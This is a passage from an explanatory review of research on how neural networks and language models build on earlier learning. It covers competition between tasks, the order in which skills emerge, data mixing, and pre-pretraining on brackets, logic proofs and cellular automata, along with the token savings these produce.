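Adam, a widely used optimizer that falls between these two, gave intermediate results in the simplified model. But Liu and colleagues used Adam when they first observed the domino effect, and their simplified model reproduces the clean pattern only with SignGD. The model therefore leaves something about the real network unexplained.

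Another of their models describes the competition with a short equation. If u_i is the fraction of task i that the network has yet to learn, and p_i is the task's frequency, then for two tasks

speed of learning task i = p_i·u_i / (p_1·u_1 + p_2·u_2 + N_0)

N_0 represents updates that benefit neither task. If we set it to zero and use frequencies of 1 and 0.1, we get the following results, where learning one task alone takes 1 unit of time.

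| | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Learning speed at the start | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Learning speed once the common task is finished | 0 | 1 |
| Time to learn 90%, training on both | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| Time to learn 90%, training on one task alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Learning the common task only delayed the rare one. The last row shows that the network would have learned the rare task in less than half the time if it had never seen the common one. The rare task's learning speed does rise elevenfold when the common task ends, which would look like strong transfer on a graph.

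Liu and colleagues also tested learning without competition. They trained networks to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99% of the time. Ordinary networks learned to square the common number first and the rare one later. Networks with a separate set of weights for each number didn't show this sequence, which supports the explanation that competition causes it.

Learning the earlier tasks sometimes does help. In another experiment, a network learned three tasks that appeared equally often. In each task, it had to determine whether a set of bits contained an odd number of 1s. The first task used x1 and x2, the second used x3 and x4, and the third used all four bits. The network began to improve on the third task just after it had mastered the first two.

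This timing fits two explanations. The network might be combining its answers to the first two tasks, which is enough to solve the third, or it might have had more updates available after finishing them. To find out, Liu and colleagues replaced the third task with an equally difficult one based on x5, x6, x7 and x8. The network still learned the first two tasks, so it had the same updates available afterwards, but it learned the new third task much later.

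The extra delay must therefore come from losing the connection with the earlier tasks, but this doesn't show how the connection helps. The network might reuse the two answers, or it might benefit from already having large weights on the right four inputs, as it would in a staircase.

### One fact that unlocks many others

Sometimes a network can't learn something at all until it receives a missing piece of information. Suppose a surveyor has accurate maps of two islands but doesn't know where one island is relative to the other. A single measurement from a town on the first island to a town on the second is enough to locate every town on one relative to every town on the other.

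*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, preprint, September 2026) studied a network in much the same situation. The network assigns a position to each item and a displacement, such as "two steps east", to each relation. Training adjusts the positions and displacements until the displacement for each known fact leads from the first item to the second. The network is linear, meaning it has no non-linear function between its layers, so its learning is much easier to predict mathematically.

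The network first learned two separate structures that used the same relations. Rydel then added one fact connecting them and tested 80 other comparisons between the two structures, none of which were in the training data. The results below are averages over 200 artificial worlds.

| Layers | Correct before the link | Correct 30,000 passes later, with the link | Correct 30,000 passes later, without it |
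|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 77.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 80.0 | 0.0 |

The networks without the link continued training on their original facts but never learned the comparisons. Those facts determine the shape of the second structure but not its position, so many arrangements fit them equally well, and more training on the same facts can't narrow them down. The link fixes the position, which determines all 80 comparisons at once.

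Networks with one layer still needed a median of 24,082 passes through the data to get 72 of the 80 comparisons right, and those with three layers needed 2,250. The process also disturbed earlier knowledge. In 468 of the 600 runs with a link, the network got at least one of the original facts wrong at some point, but it later recovered all the facts in 467 of those runs.

For this result, the displacements must add up consistently, and the missing fact must concern the only thing the existing facts leave open. The network also saw the linking fact on every pass, together with all the old facts. Rydel didn't test non-linear networks. He cites earlier benchmarks in which language models could repeat an edited fact but failed to update other answers that depended on it, so one new fact doesn't always have such broad effects.

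A second link between the same two islands would add nothing, since the first already fixed their relative position. But the process could repeat with new islands. If each has ten towns, linking the second island to the first settles 100 pairs of towns, the third settles 200 more, and the fourth another 300. The number of settled pairs grows with the square of the number of islands, so φ is ½ if progress is measured in pairs, although islands are added at a constant rate. This assumes that every island takes the same amount of training, and Rydel tested only one link.

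### Which speed-ups can repeat?

The domino effect is the easiest to identify. If the network learns the hard task sooner when we remove the easy one from the data, the two tasks were competing for updates. Each task frees its share of the updates only once, when the network finishes learning it. With many tasks this can happen many times, but it never makes a task progress faster than it would on its own. In Liu and colleagues' simplest model, the total learning time is proportional to the number of tasks, so progress is steady at best.

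If a network takes longer to learn the hard task when the easy one is removed, the easy task was helping. In a staircase, learning one pattern strengthens the signal for the next. This can repeat for as long as the data contain another pattern that is only slightly more complex, but each pattern takes about the same time to learn. In Lee and colleagues' RL model, the signal grows stronger as rewards become more common, but that improvement can happen only once, because the share of episodes with a reward can't exceed 100%.

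Compounding is most likely when a network can reuse the same parts in many later tasks. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so the number of tasks that are easy to learn grows faster than the number of parts. Still, Lee and colleagues' learner spends most of its time learning the parts, and knowing some of them doesn't make it any quicker to learn another separately. Learning would compound only if the combinations also served as parts for further tasks. They do in the Random Hierarchy Model, but each new level there takes more data than the one before.

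## Do language models learn harder skills only after simpler ones?

Most of the results so far come from small networks and artificial tasks, where researchers know which patterns build on which. Language models learn many skills at once from ordinary text, and nobody labels the skills or their connections. Researchers can still save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during pretraining and test each one to find out when the model learned each skill.

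### The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that language models acquire skills in a stable order during pretraining. They predicted that simple skills would come before the skills built from them, and that different models would follow much the same order.

To test this, Liu and colleagues compared ten models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion weights. For each model, they used about 20 of the checkpoints its developers had released, covering at most the first trillion tokens of training. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks, most of which chain simple ones together.

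| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change a verb to its "-ing" form | run | running |
| Change it, then capitalize it | run | RUNNING |
| Translate from Spanish to English | hola | hello |
| Translate, then reverse the letters | hola | olleh |

The model sees some solved examples in its prompt and must then give exactly the right answer. A task's emergence time is the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a fixed threshold (80% in the main comparison). Copying text and working out what simple pronouns refer to emerged early, followed by switching between upper and lower case, changing word forms, and translation. Many of the harder and composite tasks emerged last.

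The composite task emerged no earlier than either of its two parts in 54 of 76 cases, before only one part in 19, and before both in 3. If the three tasks emerged in random order, without ties, each outcome would occur about 25 times, so the tendency is strong. However, Liu and colleagues list only 38 composite tasks, and their main text doesn't explain why there are twice as many cases. They also count ties as following the expected order, and with so few checkpoints, a model could learn two skills billions of tokens apart and still appear to learn them together.

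All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involved finding a first letter. This may be because a composite can be easier than one of its parts. To give the first letter of the French for "hello", a model needs only the "b" of "bonjour", not the whole word.

The models learned the tasks in similar orders. Liu and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across all 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for two 7-billion-weight models from the same family, one trained largely on code and the other on natural language. Part of the agreement may come from tasks that a model never learned, since these all share last place in its ranking.

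The agreement also depends on the definition of emergence. When Liu and colleagues instead used the point at which a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They suggest this definition is too lenient for weak models. For example, a model whose best score on a task is 10% reaches half of that score at 5%, when it still can't do the task in any useful sense.

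### Predicting a learning curve from the inside

Liu and colleagues also looked for this order inside the models. For each task, they collected prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged its internal activity just before it began each answer. The result is a list of numbers called a function vector. Tasks with similar function vectors tended to have similar learning curves.

They then hid the learning curve of one composite task at a time and estimated it from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. On average, the estimates accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in the real curves, depending on the model. For translating French into English and capitalizing the result, the figure was 99% in one model, but for English into French it was only 51%.

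When these estimates were based on only the simple tasks, the typical error rose in every model, by an average of 13.5 percentage points. The curves of composite tasks therefore share something that their component tasks don't explain, perhaps the time it takes to learn to chain operations at all.

This method estimates a task's missing curve from the other tasks' scores at the same stage of training, so it doesn't forecast future scores. It also needs a function vector, which researchers can calculate only once the model can answer at least some of the prompts.

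### Learning in parallel

Skills can emerge in a fixed order even if the model starts learning one before it has finished learning another. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, tested whether learning overlaps in this way. They trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, each starting from different random weights, and gave them 96 language tests every 100 training steps. Each test measures how often the model gives a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair than to the incorrect one.

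All the copies ended up above chance on 64 of the tests and tended to learn them in the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74. This order could arise if a model began to improve on the harder tests only after mastering the easier ones (sequential learning), or if it improved on all of them from the start but at different speeds (parallel learning). Evanson and colleagues found that performance began to improve within the first 300 steps on 95% of the tests, including those that the models took longest to learn.

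Some of that early improvement may come from shortcuts. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" over "are" just by matching the verb to the nearest noun, "lady", so Evanson and colleagues separately analyzed sentences where the nearest noun would give the wrong verb. On the hardest construction they examined this way, the models never did better than chance. A score can therefore start to rise before a model begins to learn the rule being tested.

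Skills learned in parallel can still emerge in a fixed order. Suppose a model's errors on skill A halve with every block of training, its errors on skill B every two blocks, and its errors on skill C every four. The fourth column below shows its accuracy on a composite task that needs both A and B, assuming errors on the two are independent. The scores are invented.

| Blocks of training | Skill A | Skill B | A and B together | Skill C |
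|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 15% | 16% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 38% | 29% |
| 4 | 94% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 94% | 93% | 75% |

Every score rises from the first block. But if a skill counts as having emerged when its score reaches 75%, A emerges after two blocks, B after four, the composite shortly after that, and C after eight. A study that recorded only these times would find a regular order.

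### Why order doesn't prove dependence

Skill C in this example is unrelated to A and B, and could be learned last simply because it is rare. If the error on each skill halves after a fixed number of examples of that skill, and A appears twice as often as B and four times as often as C, the model will produce exactly these curves, and removing A from the data would not delay C.

Agreement between models doesn't rule out frequency as the explanation, because large collections of text share many of the same common and rare patterns. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of complexity and frequency, since simple sentences are both less complex than nested ones and more frequent.

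Liu and colleagues' composite tasks are better evidence because we know the parts of each one. But a composite is usually harder than its parts because the model has to get every step right. The model will therefore usually pass any fixed threshold on the parts first, whether or not learning them helped it learn the composite faster.

A skill may not depend on an earlier one even if it starts to improve only once the earlier one is fully learned. The domino effect produces the same pattern between unrelated tasks that compete for updates. As with the smaller networks, researchers have to intervene in training to tell these cases apart.

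### Mixing simpler skills into the training data

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) varied the training data to test whether learning one skill helps a model learn another. They count one skill as helping another if a model trained on an even mix of the two needs no more data to learn the target skill than a model trained on the target alone. The total includes the data for the helping skill, so the test requires strong transfer.

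One of Chen and colleagues' tasks is a chain of small logic puzzles. Given "r = 1", "y = not r" and "b = not y", in any order, the model must work out the value of one letter. Finding y takes one more reasoning step than finding r, and finding b takes one more than finding y. They trained a language model with 125 million weights only on questions about the third letter in the chain, and compared this with training on an even mix of questions about the first, second and third.

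A model trained on a mix of third-letter questions and easier ones reached the same loss on third-letter questions in 35.9% fewer steps than a model trained on third-letter questions alone. Only a third of the examples in the mix were third-letter questions, so the model needed about a fifth as many of them.

Learning one skill can speed up the learning of another, even when the second doesn't logically depend on the first. In three-digit addition, the ones digit of the answer doesn't depend on the tens digits. Yet a model trained on both digits learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps than a model trained on the ones digit alone.

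Chen and colleagues found smaller effects in ordinary language tasks. When training a model to write questions in Spanish, they replaced three quarters of the examples with equal amounts of English question writing, Spanish question answering and English question answering. The final loss was 4.1% lower than with Spanish question writing alone.

Such relationships were hard to find in some datasets. When Chen and colleagues grouped a collection of instructions by type, training on almost any group helped with every other (97.4% of the possible links), so there was little to gain from choosing carefully which groups to train on. When they grouped legal texts by source, they found only 3.9% of the possible links. A third dataset, grouped by kind of task, had 42.7%.

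The savings on the puzzles and on addition were each measured for one skill at one level of loss, so they can't distinguish a head start from faster learning. They also don't show whether the benefit grows along the chain, making the fourth letter easier to learn than the third.

Training on something quite different can also help a model learn skills sooner. In *Logic Before Language*, a model that Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained on formal logic before text reached 80% average accuracy on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text.

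### Blocking an early feature

Mixing data changes many things about training at once. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues instead targeted one internal feature of BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. Like other modern language models, BERT contains attention heads, components that determine how strongly each word draws on each of the others.

Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations as it trains. When the model fills in "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may focus on the verb "builds" and another on the adjective "ugly". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. It appeared abruptly, as do induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. Soon afterwards, the model's scores on a grammar test rose sharply. Both jumps happened during a steep fall in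 the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and both still appeared when the team replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones.

This sequence alone has the same weakness as the others. Across runs that differed only in their random seed, models with a stronger syntactic structure weren't better at grammar. So Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that either penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table shows each version's average over three runs after 100,000 steps. The fine-tuning score is an average over a standard set of language tasks. Higher is better for both the fine-tuning and grammar scores.

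| Treatment of the syntactic structure | Loss | Grammar test | Fine-tuning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the later jump in grammar scores. This is much better evidence of dependence than the order of the two jumps. Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary for grammatical ability, but the suppressed models still scored 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, so they evidently learned a good deal of grammar without it.

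Encouraging models to learn the simple syntactic feature early improved the loss at first, but by 100,000 steps these models had by far the highest loss, so learning it early can also hurt. Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between strategies. When they suppressed the feature, the loss dropped suddenly at around 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop, which suggests that the model had found another useful strategy that the syntactic one normally crowds out.

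Suppressing the syntactic structure for 3,000 steps made it form sooner than usual and more strongly, and the loss was slightly lower. That advantage was no longer statistically significant after longer training. Suppressing the structure for much longer stopped it from forming in the usual abrupt way. The worst time to lift the suppression was around 6,000 steps, while the model was adopting the other strategy.

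The experiment is stronger evidence that grammar depends on attention between related words than that learning this attention first speeds up later learning. Because the penalty stays in force while the model learns grammar, it prevents the model from using this attention as well as from learning it earlier. A model that couldn't use it would do worse even if learning it first had no effect on how fast the model learned anything else.

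### Does knowing more make new facts easier to learn?

Facts allow a cleaner test because researchers can invent ones about subjects that are either familiar or new to the model. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used short biographies that gave a birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. A fifth of the people were celebrities whose names had probably appeared in the models' pretraining data, and the rest were made up. All the details were invented, even for the celebrities.

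Ou and colleagues continued pretraining four models, with 124 million to 1.3 billion weights, on these biographies. The models learned the details about celebrities more easily than those about made-up people, and their scores on the celebrities stayed higher. These details were false, so the models could not have known them beforehand. The gap therefore looks more like faster learning than a head start, but Ou and colleagues give only the learning curves and don't calculate how much training the familiar names saved.

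A model may learn facts about celebrities faster partly because their names are easier to tell apart, without using anything else it knows about them. Ou and colleagues built the made-up names by combining first, middle and last names from shared lists, so "Liora Shane Driscoll" could share each part of her name with another made-up person.

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) used real facts. They chose 100 people and places, half of them common in a large pretraining dataset and half less common, and trained three models on up-to-date versions of their Wikipedia pages. After each pass through the data, they asked ten questions about each subject. They counted a subject as learned when the model's answers contained, on average, at least 60% of the words in the correct answers.

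Mousavi and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of whether the model learned a subject was how often it appeared in the earlier data, and they conclude that learning new facts depends heavily on earlier exposure. But their average scores point to a simpler explanation. The table compares each model's score before training with its score at its best checkpoint. The starting scores are the best scores minus the reported gains.

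| Model | Common subjects | Gain | Less common subjects | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 49% → 56% | 7 | 33% → 42% | 9 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 60% → 63% | 3 | 44% → 47% | 3 |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 38% → 50% | 12 | 22% → 33% | 11 |

Both groups gained almost the same amount. Common subjects started about 16 points higher, so more of them were close enough to 60% to pass it with a small gain. On these averages, earlier exposure gave the models higher starting scores on common subjects but did not clearly make them improve faster.

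Models also repeatedly learned a subject and then forgot it a few passes later, even as the loss continued to fall. To check whether they needed more training, Mousavi and colleagues trained the smallest model for 100 passes on just the main page for each subject. Its score on the questions peaked at about 38% within five passes and then fell to between 20% and 23%.

That instability may be partly due to their training method, LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Ou and colleagues' models improved steadily until their scores levelled off, but they were learning short sentences written from templates, which is easier than extracting facts from encyclopedia articles.

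If familiarity does speed up learning, the effect could in principle compound, because each new fact about a person would make that person more familiar and the next fact easier to learn. Neither experiment tests this. Ou and colleagues presented all five facts about each person together. A proper test would introduce them in stages and measure whether the fifth took less training than the second. The model would also have to retain the earlier facts long enough for them to help, and Mousavi and colleagues' models often didn't. The clearest measured reductions in training so far are in Chen, Roberts and colleagues' logic puzzles and addition problems, which took roughly one third fewer steps, but each figure covers a single skill.

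## Does training on simpler or artificial data first speed up language learning?

A model may learn new text faster after training on other text because it already knows some of what the new text teaches. Researchers can largely rule this out by first training the model on artificial data that contain no words and no facts about the world, such as strings of brackets, steps in logical proofs, or patterns generated by a simple program. This short phase before ordinary pretraining is called pre-pretraining.

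A model trained only on brackets should be no better at predicting English than an untrained one. In some experiments, researchers replace the parts of the network that represent individual tokens with random ones and keep only the layers in between. If the model then learns English faster, either those layers have learned something general about handling sequences, or their weights are just a better starting point than the usual random ones.

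### Brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million weights on about 665 million tokens of web text, after various first phases of training. The table shows the final loss on text, with a margin of about ±0.016 on each figure. For the artificial languages, the figures come from the best first-phase length they tried.

| First phase | Example | Loss on text |
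|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.780 |
| One type of bracket | ((())) | 3.760 |
| Many types, properly nested | ([{}]) | 3.743 |
| Many types, pairs may cross | ([{])} | 3.741 |
| Copying a sequence | 123123 | 3.792 |
| Random integers | | 3.798 |
| Random 0s and 1s | | 3.810 |
| Other web text | | 3.754 |

Random strings made the model worse at English than no first phase, so extra training steps don't help by themselves. Hu and colleagues also generated imitations of the crossing-bracket data that matched how often single symbols, pairs or triples occurred but ignored the rule that every bracket must close. All of these helped less than the real bracket data, and the imitation that matched triples came closest.

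Training on brackets for too long reduced the benefit. Crossing brackets helped most after 500 steps, the shortest phase tested, and nested brackets after about 1,000. With longer phases, the final loss on text rose again. The extra steps may have specialized the network for brackets or reduced its plasticity (its ability to learn new data), but the experiment doesn't show which.

The best-known result comes from a larger model with 1 billion weights. Trained only on text, it used 1.63 billion tokens. When it trained on crossing brackets first, it reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens (1.10 billion, including about 0.03 billion tokens of brackets).

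Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model kept using what it had learned from brackets. After the bracket phase, they found the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. Once the smaller model had learned English, they switched off the other half. The model predicted English better with the bracket heads than with a random half of its heads, though not as well as with all of them.

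### How reliable is the saving?

For the smaller model, however, most of the saving doesn't depend on the data being artificial (last row of the table). Training on crossing brackets for 500 steps replaced about 3,600 steps of text, and training on other web text for 500 steps replaced about 3,300. After subtracting those 500 steps, the savings are 31% and 28%. Both runs warmed up the learning rate (the size of each update) a second time, so the web text phase was not the same as 500 more steps of ordinary training.

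These large savings also come from small differences in loss. Training on crossing brackets first lowered the final loss by only 1%, but the loss was falling so slowly by then that the ordinary model needed thousands of steps to make up the difference. A small change in either model's loss can therefore change the saving greatly.

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* repeated the experiment in six European languages, with three model sizes, three random seeds and two tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens). For the smallest models, there were 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and bracket data. Pre-pretraining reduced the number of tokens needed in all three runs for 20 combinations, increased it in all three for 6, and gave mixed results for the other 22.

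If each run were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, we would expect about 6 combinations to gain in every run. Brackets therefore tend to help, although the combinations are not independent, because several are compared with the same ordinary model. English had the most consistent results, with 7 of its 8 combinations gaining in every run.

The tokenizer also mattered. With Llama's tokenizer, 15 of 24 combinations gained every time, compared with 5 of 24 with Gemma's. The researchers write each bracket as a number, and Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into separate digits.

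### Longer runs and larger models

Cheng and colleagues used logical proofs instead of brackets. A program built the proofs from 247 rules of inference, such as "if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true". The model, which had 254 million weights, learned to predict each next step. It trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they replaced the proofs with brackets or with simple procedures such as sorting a list.

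| First phase | Final loss on text | Accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.414 | 77.3% |
| Simple procedures | 2.406 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 2.405 | 80.3% |
| Logical proofs | 2.405 | 87.4% |

Cheng and colleagues report perplexity, which is e^loss, and the table gives the corresponding losses. The models that started with brackets and with proofs reached the same loss, but the one that started with proofs scored 7 points higher on the tasks. So a first phase can improve particular skills a lot while barely lowering the loss.

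The saving of 36 billion tokens is less certain than the final scores. It is based on when each model reached an average of 80%. The ordinary model finished below 80%, so it must have reached that level earlier and then declined, and a small fluctuation could have changed the figure considerably. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%, which favours pre-pretraining. Each result comes from a single run.

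Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested models with 500 million to 7 billion weights. In their main experiments, models trained for 500 steps on crossing brackets (about 1 billion tokens), then on 21 billion tokens from one of four text collections. Averaged over the four collections, starting with brackets raised the mean score on ten benchmarks by 0.8 points at 500 million weights, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Starting with ordinary text instead changed the score by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points, so the artificial data made a difference here.

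They then trained the model with 3 billion weights for longer, on mostly web text. When trained on brackets first, it scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, compared with 62.0 after 84 billion without the brackets. Starting with brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens of text, or about 20 billion if we count the brackets.

### Grammar or retrieval?

Hu and colleagues attributed the benefit of brackets to their hierarchical structure, which resembles grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. The improvement exceeded the normal variation between checkpoints in only one of 12 combinations of model size and text collection. They also tested how well the models predicted a list of words that had appeared earlier in a passage. Brackets improved these predictions in all 12 combinations, and by more than the normal variation in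 7.

Results with other artificial data supported the same explanation. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They have no nested structure, but training on them first raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points in a model with 3 billion weights. Training first on the task of removing duplicates from a list lowered the average by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that brackets and cellular automata teach a model to find a particular earlier position in a sequence. Removing duplicates only requires the model to keep track of which symbols have appeared.

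This explanation fits the results, but it rests on only four kinds of artificial data. It also doesn't explain why the benchmark gains disappeared on one of the text collections. There, the models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights got better at retrieving the word list, but their benchmark averages changed by −0.5 and 0.0 points.

### Is the first phase worth its compute?

A developer could always spend the compute for a first phase on more ordinary text. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, therefore fixed the total compute and gave between 1% and 10% of it to the first phase. They compared this with spending all of it on text in three situations:

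- With only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating that text gave a lower loss than any of the artificial data.
- With plentiful text, no artificial first phase significantly lowered the loss at any of three compute budgets. The fitted scaling laws gave no sign that one would do so at larger budgets.
- In a run of 50 billion tokens with 881 million weights, replacing 0.5 billion tokens of text with brackets or cellular automata improved neither the loss nor the average score on a set of 22 benchmarks.

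Stern and colleagues also found that some previously reported gains depended on the ordinary model's starting weights. They first reproduced a published experiment in which training on data from cellular automata first lowered perplexity by 5.4%. They then made the random numbers that initially represent each token much smaller. This lowered the ordinary model's perplexity by 9.0%, and the advantage of the cellular automata disappeared. Part of the reported gain may therefore have come from correcting poor starting weights, which a developer can do without extra training.

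Some benefit remained when the artificial data was added on top of the text budget. Brackets and cellular automata helped a model with 336 million weights when it had 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even compared with the best starting weights. By 1 billion tokens, the benefit over those starting weights had disappeared.

This result conflicts with Yamaguchi and colleagues' gains at 100 billion tokens. Counting the brackets as part of training doesn't resolve the conflict, because they account for only about 1% of that run. But the studies used different text, optimizers and benchmarks, and Stern and colleagues mainly measured loss. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested larger models, but they didn't vary the starting weights. Repeating their experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model with several kinds of starting weights would show whether the gain persists.

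Researchers also disagree about what the models retain. Stern and colleagues kept testing models on the artificial data after the switch to text, and found that the models immediately began to forget it. When the same data was mixed into every batch, the models retained the skill, but their loss on text didn't improve significantly. However, a model that forgets how to predict brackets may still retain something useful it learned from them, as Hu and colleagues' test of the attention heads suggests.

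### A lasting lead or a widening gap?

The number of tokens saved grows from about half a billion in Hu and colleagues' experiment to more than 20 billion in the longer runs. A constant gap between two flattening loss curves also produces growing savings, so this growth does not by itself show that the benefit increases with training. In the invented figures below, loss falls by 0.10 each time the amount of text doubles, and the pre-pretrained model's loss is always 0.05 lower.

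| Tokens of text | Ordinary model's loss | Pre-pretrained model's loss | Tokens the ordinary model needs to match it | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.50 | 3.45 | 1.41 billion | 0.41 billion |
| 2 billion | 3.40 | 3.35 | 2.83 billion | 0.83 billion |
| 4 billion | 3.30 | 3.25 | 5.66 billion | 1.66 billion |
| 8 billion | 3.20 | 3.15 | 11.31 billion | 3.31 billion |

The number of tokens saved doubles from each row to the next, but the share saved stays at 29%, whereas compounding would require that share to keep growing. On curves like these, a lasting head start and a constant rate gain are the same thing. The pre-pretrained model improves 41% faster when the two models are compared at the same loss, but they improve equally fast when compared after the same amount of text.

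The published results show no such growth. The saving was 33% in Hu and colleagues' run with 1 billion weights, and at least 25% in Yamaguchi and colleagues' much longer one. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the model that started with proofs had a clearly lower loss within the first billion tokens of text, and the gap stayed stable for the rest of the run. Since that model began with random token representations, it must have learned English faster for a short time at the start.

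Yamaguchi and colleagues compared benchmark averages at several points in their longer runs. The table shows how many points ahead the pre-pretrained model was.

| Tokens of text | 3 billion weights, web text only | 3 billion weights, mixed text | 7 billion weights, mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 42 billion | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 63 billion | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 75.5 billion | | | 1.0 |
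| 84 billion | 0.8 | 1.3 | |
| 100 billion | 1.6 | 1.2 | |

The lead never disappears, but it doesn't grow steadily. In two of the columns it is largest at the last measurement, which could be the start of a widening gap or another fluctuation. In Stern and colleagues' experiments with the best starting weights, the gap closed. Overall, the evidence suggests that the lead opens early and then persists or fades.

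### Putting easier text first

Developers can also start with simpler examples of real text, an approach called curriculum learning. Ordinary text has no labelled steps like those in Chen, Roberts and colleagues' logic puzzles, so researchers must estimate its difficulty. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used six measures, including length, variety of vocabulary and Flesch Reading Ease, a readability score based on the lengths of words and sentences.

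They first trained models with 500 million weights on 10 billion tokens of text, sorted by one measure at a time. For roughly the first 4 billion tokens, sorting by five of the six measures gave better average accuracy on eight benchmarks than random order. Most of these advantages had shrunk or disappeared by the end of training.

Ordering the data worked better as a warm-up, with 10 billion ordered tokens followed by 10 billion in random order. The model needed 40% fewer steps to match the best accuracy of a model trained in random order throughout when the warm-up data was ordered by Flesch score, and 20.7% fewer when it was ordered by text length.

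The 40% figure doesn't isolate the effect of order. The schedule took at least 30 times as much text from the last tenth of the difficulty scale as from the first, so the two models also trained on different text. It's also unclear whether this model started with easy text. Zhang and colleagues describe sorting texts from low scores to high, but a high Flesch score means easy text. If they didn't reverse the scale, the model started with the hardest text. That would fit the earlier test, in which Flesch was the only measure that put the model behind at first.

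Zhang and colleagues trained new models in three other set-ups on the same early text in random order, to separate the effects of order and selection. These models did better than the ordinary model but worse than the models that saw the text in order, so both selection and order helped.

They also extended one warm-up run, which used variety of vocabulary, to 100 billion tokens, five times as much text as in the original run. Its accuracy lead over the ordinary model did not widen, going from 3.5% in the original run to about 3.1% in the longer one.

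## How much new-task data does pretraining save?

Unlike brackets and cellular automata, which contain nothing about any particular task, ordinary pretraining data contains a great deal. Developers often have only a small dataset for the task they care about, so one way to measure the value of pretraining is by how much task data it replaces.

### Effective data transferred

In the Python experiments described earlier, Hernandez and colleagues called the extra data that a from-scratch model would have needed to match the pretrained one the effective data transferred. It followed a power law:

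D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both measured in characters. N is the number of weights, excluding token and position embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, the fit gave k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774, so D_T is about 142 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. The measured value, mentioned earlier, was 1,000 times, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two for a single model. The table applies the formula to the same model with different amounts of Python.

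| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Python saved (characters) | Saved ÷ used | Value of one more character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 117 million | 1,170 | 210 |
| 1 million | 177 million | 177 | 33 |
| 10 million | 268 million | 27 | 6 |

The last column, 1 + α·D_T/D_F, shows how many more characters a from-scratch model at the same loss would need to match the benefit of one more character of fine-tuning.

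α would be 0 for a pure head start and 1 for a pure rate gain, so the fitted value of 0.18 is much closer to a head start. The rate gain is still large at first, when each new character has the same effect as 210 would without pretraining, but it fades quickly. If gains compounded, the values in the last column would rise.

The comparison reverses if both models have the same amount of Python. Going from 100,000 to 1 million characters multiplies the from-scratch model's effective data by ten, but the pretrained model's by only about 1.5. The pretrained model is far ahead and has less left to gain.

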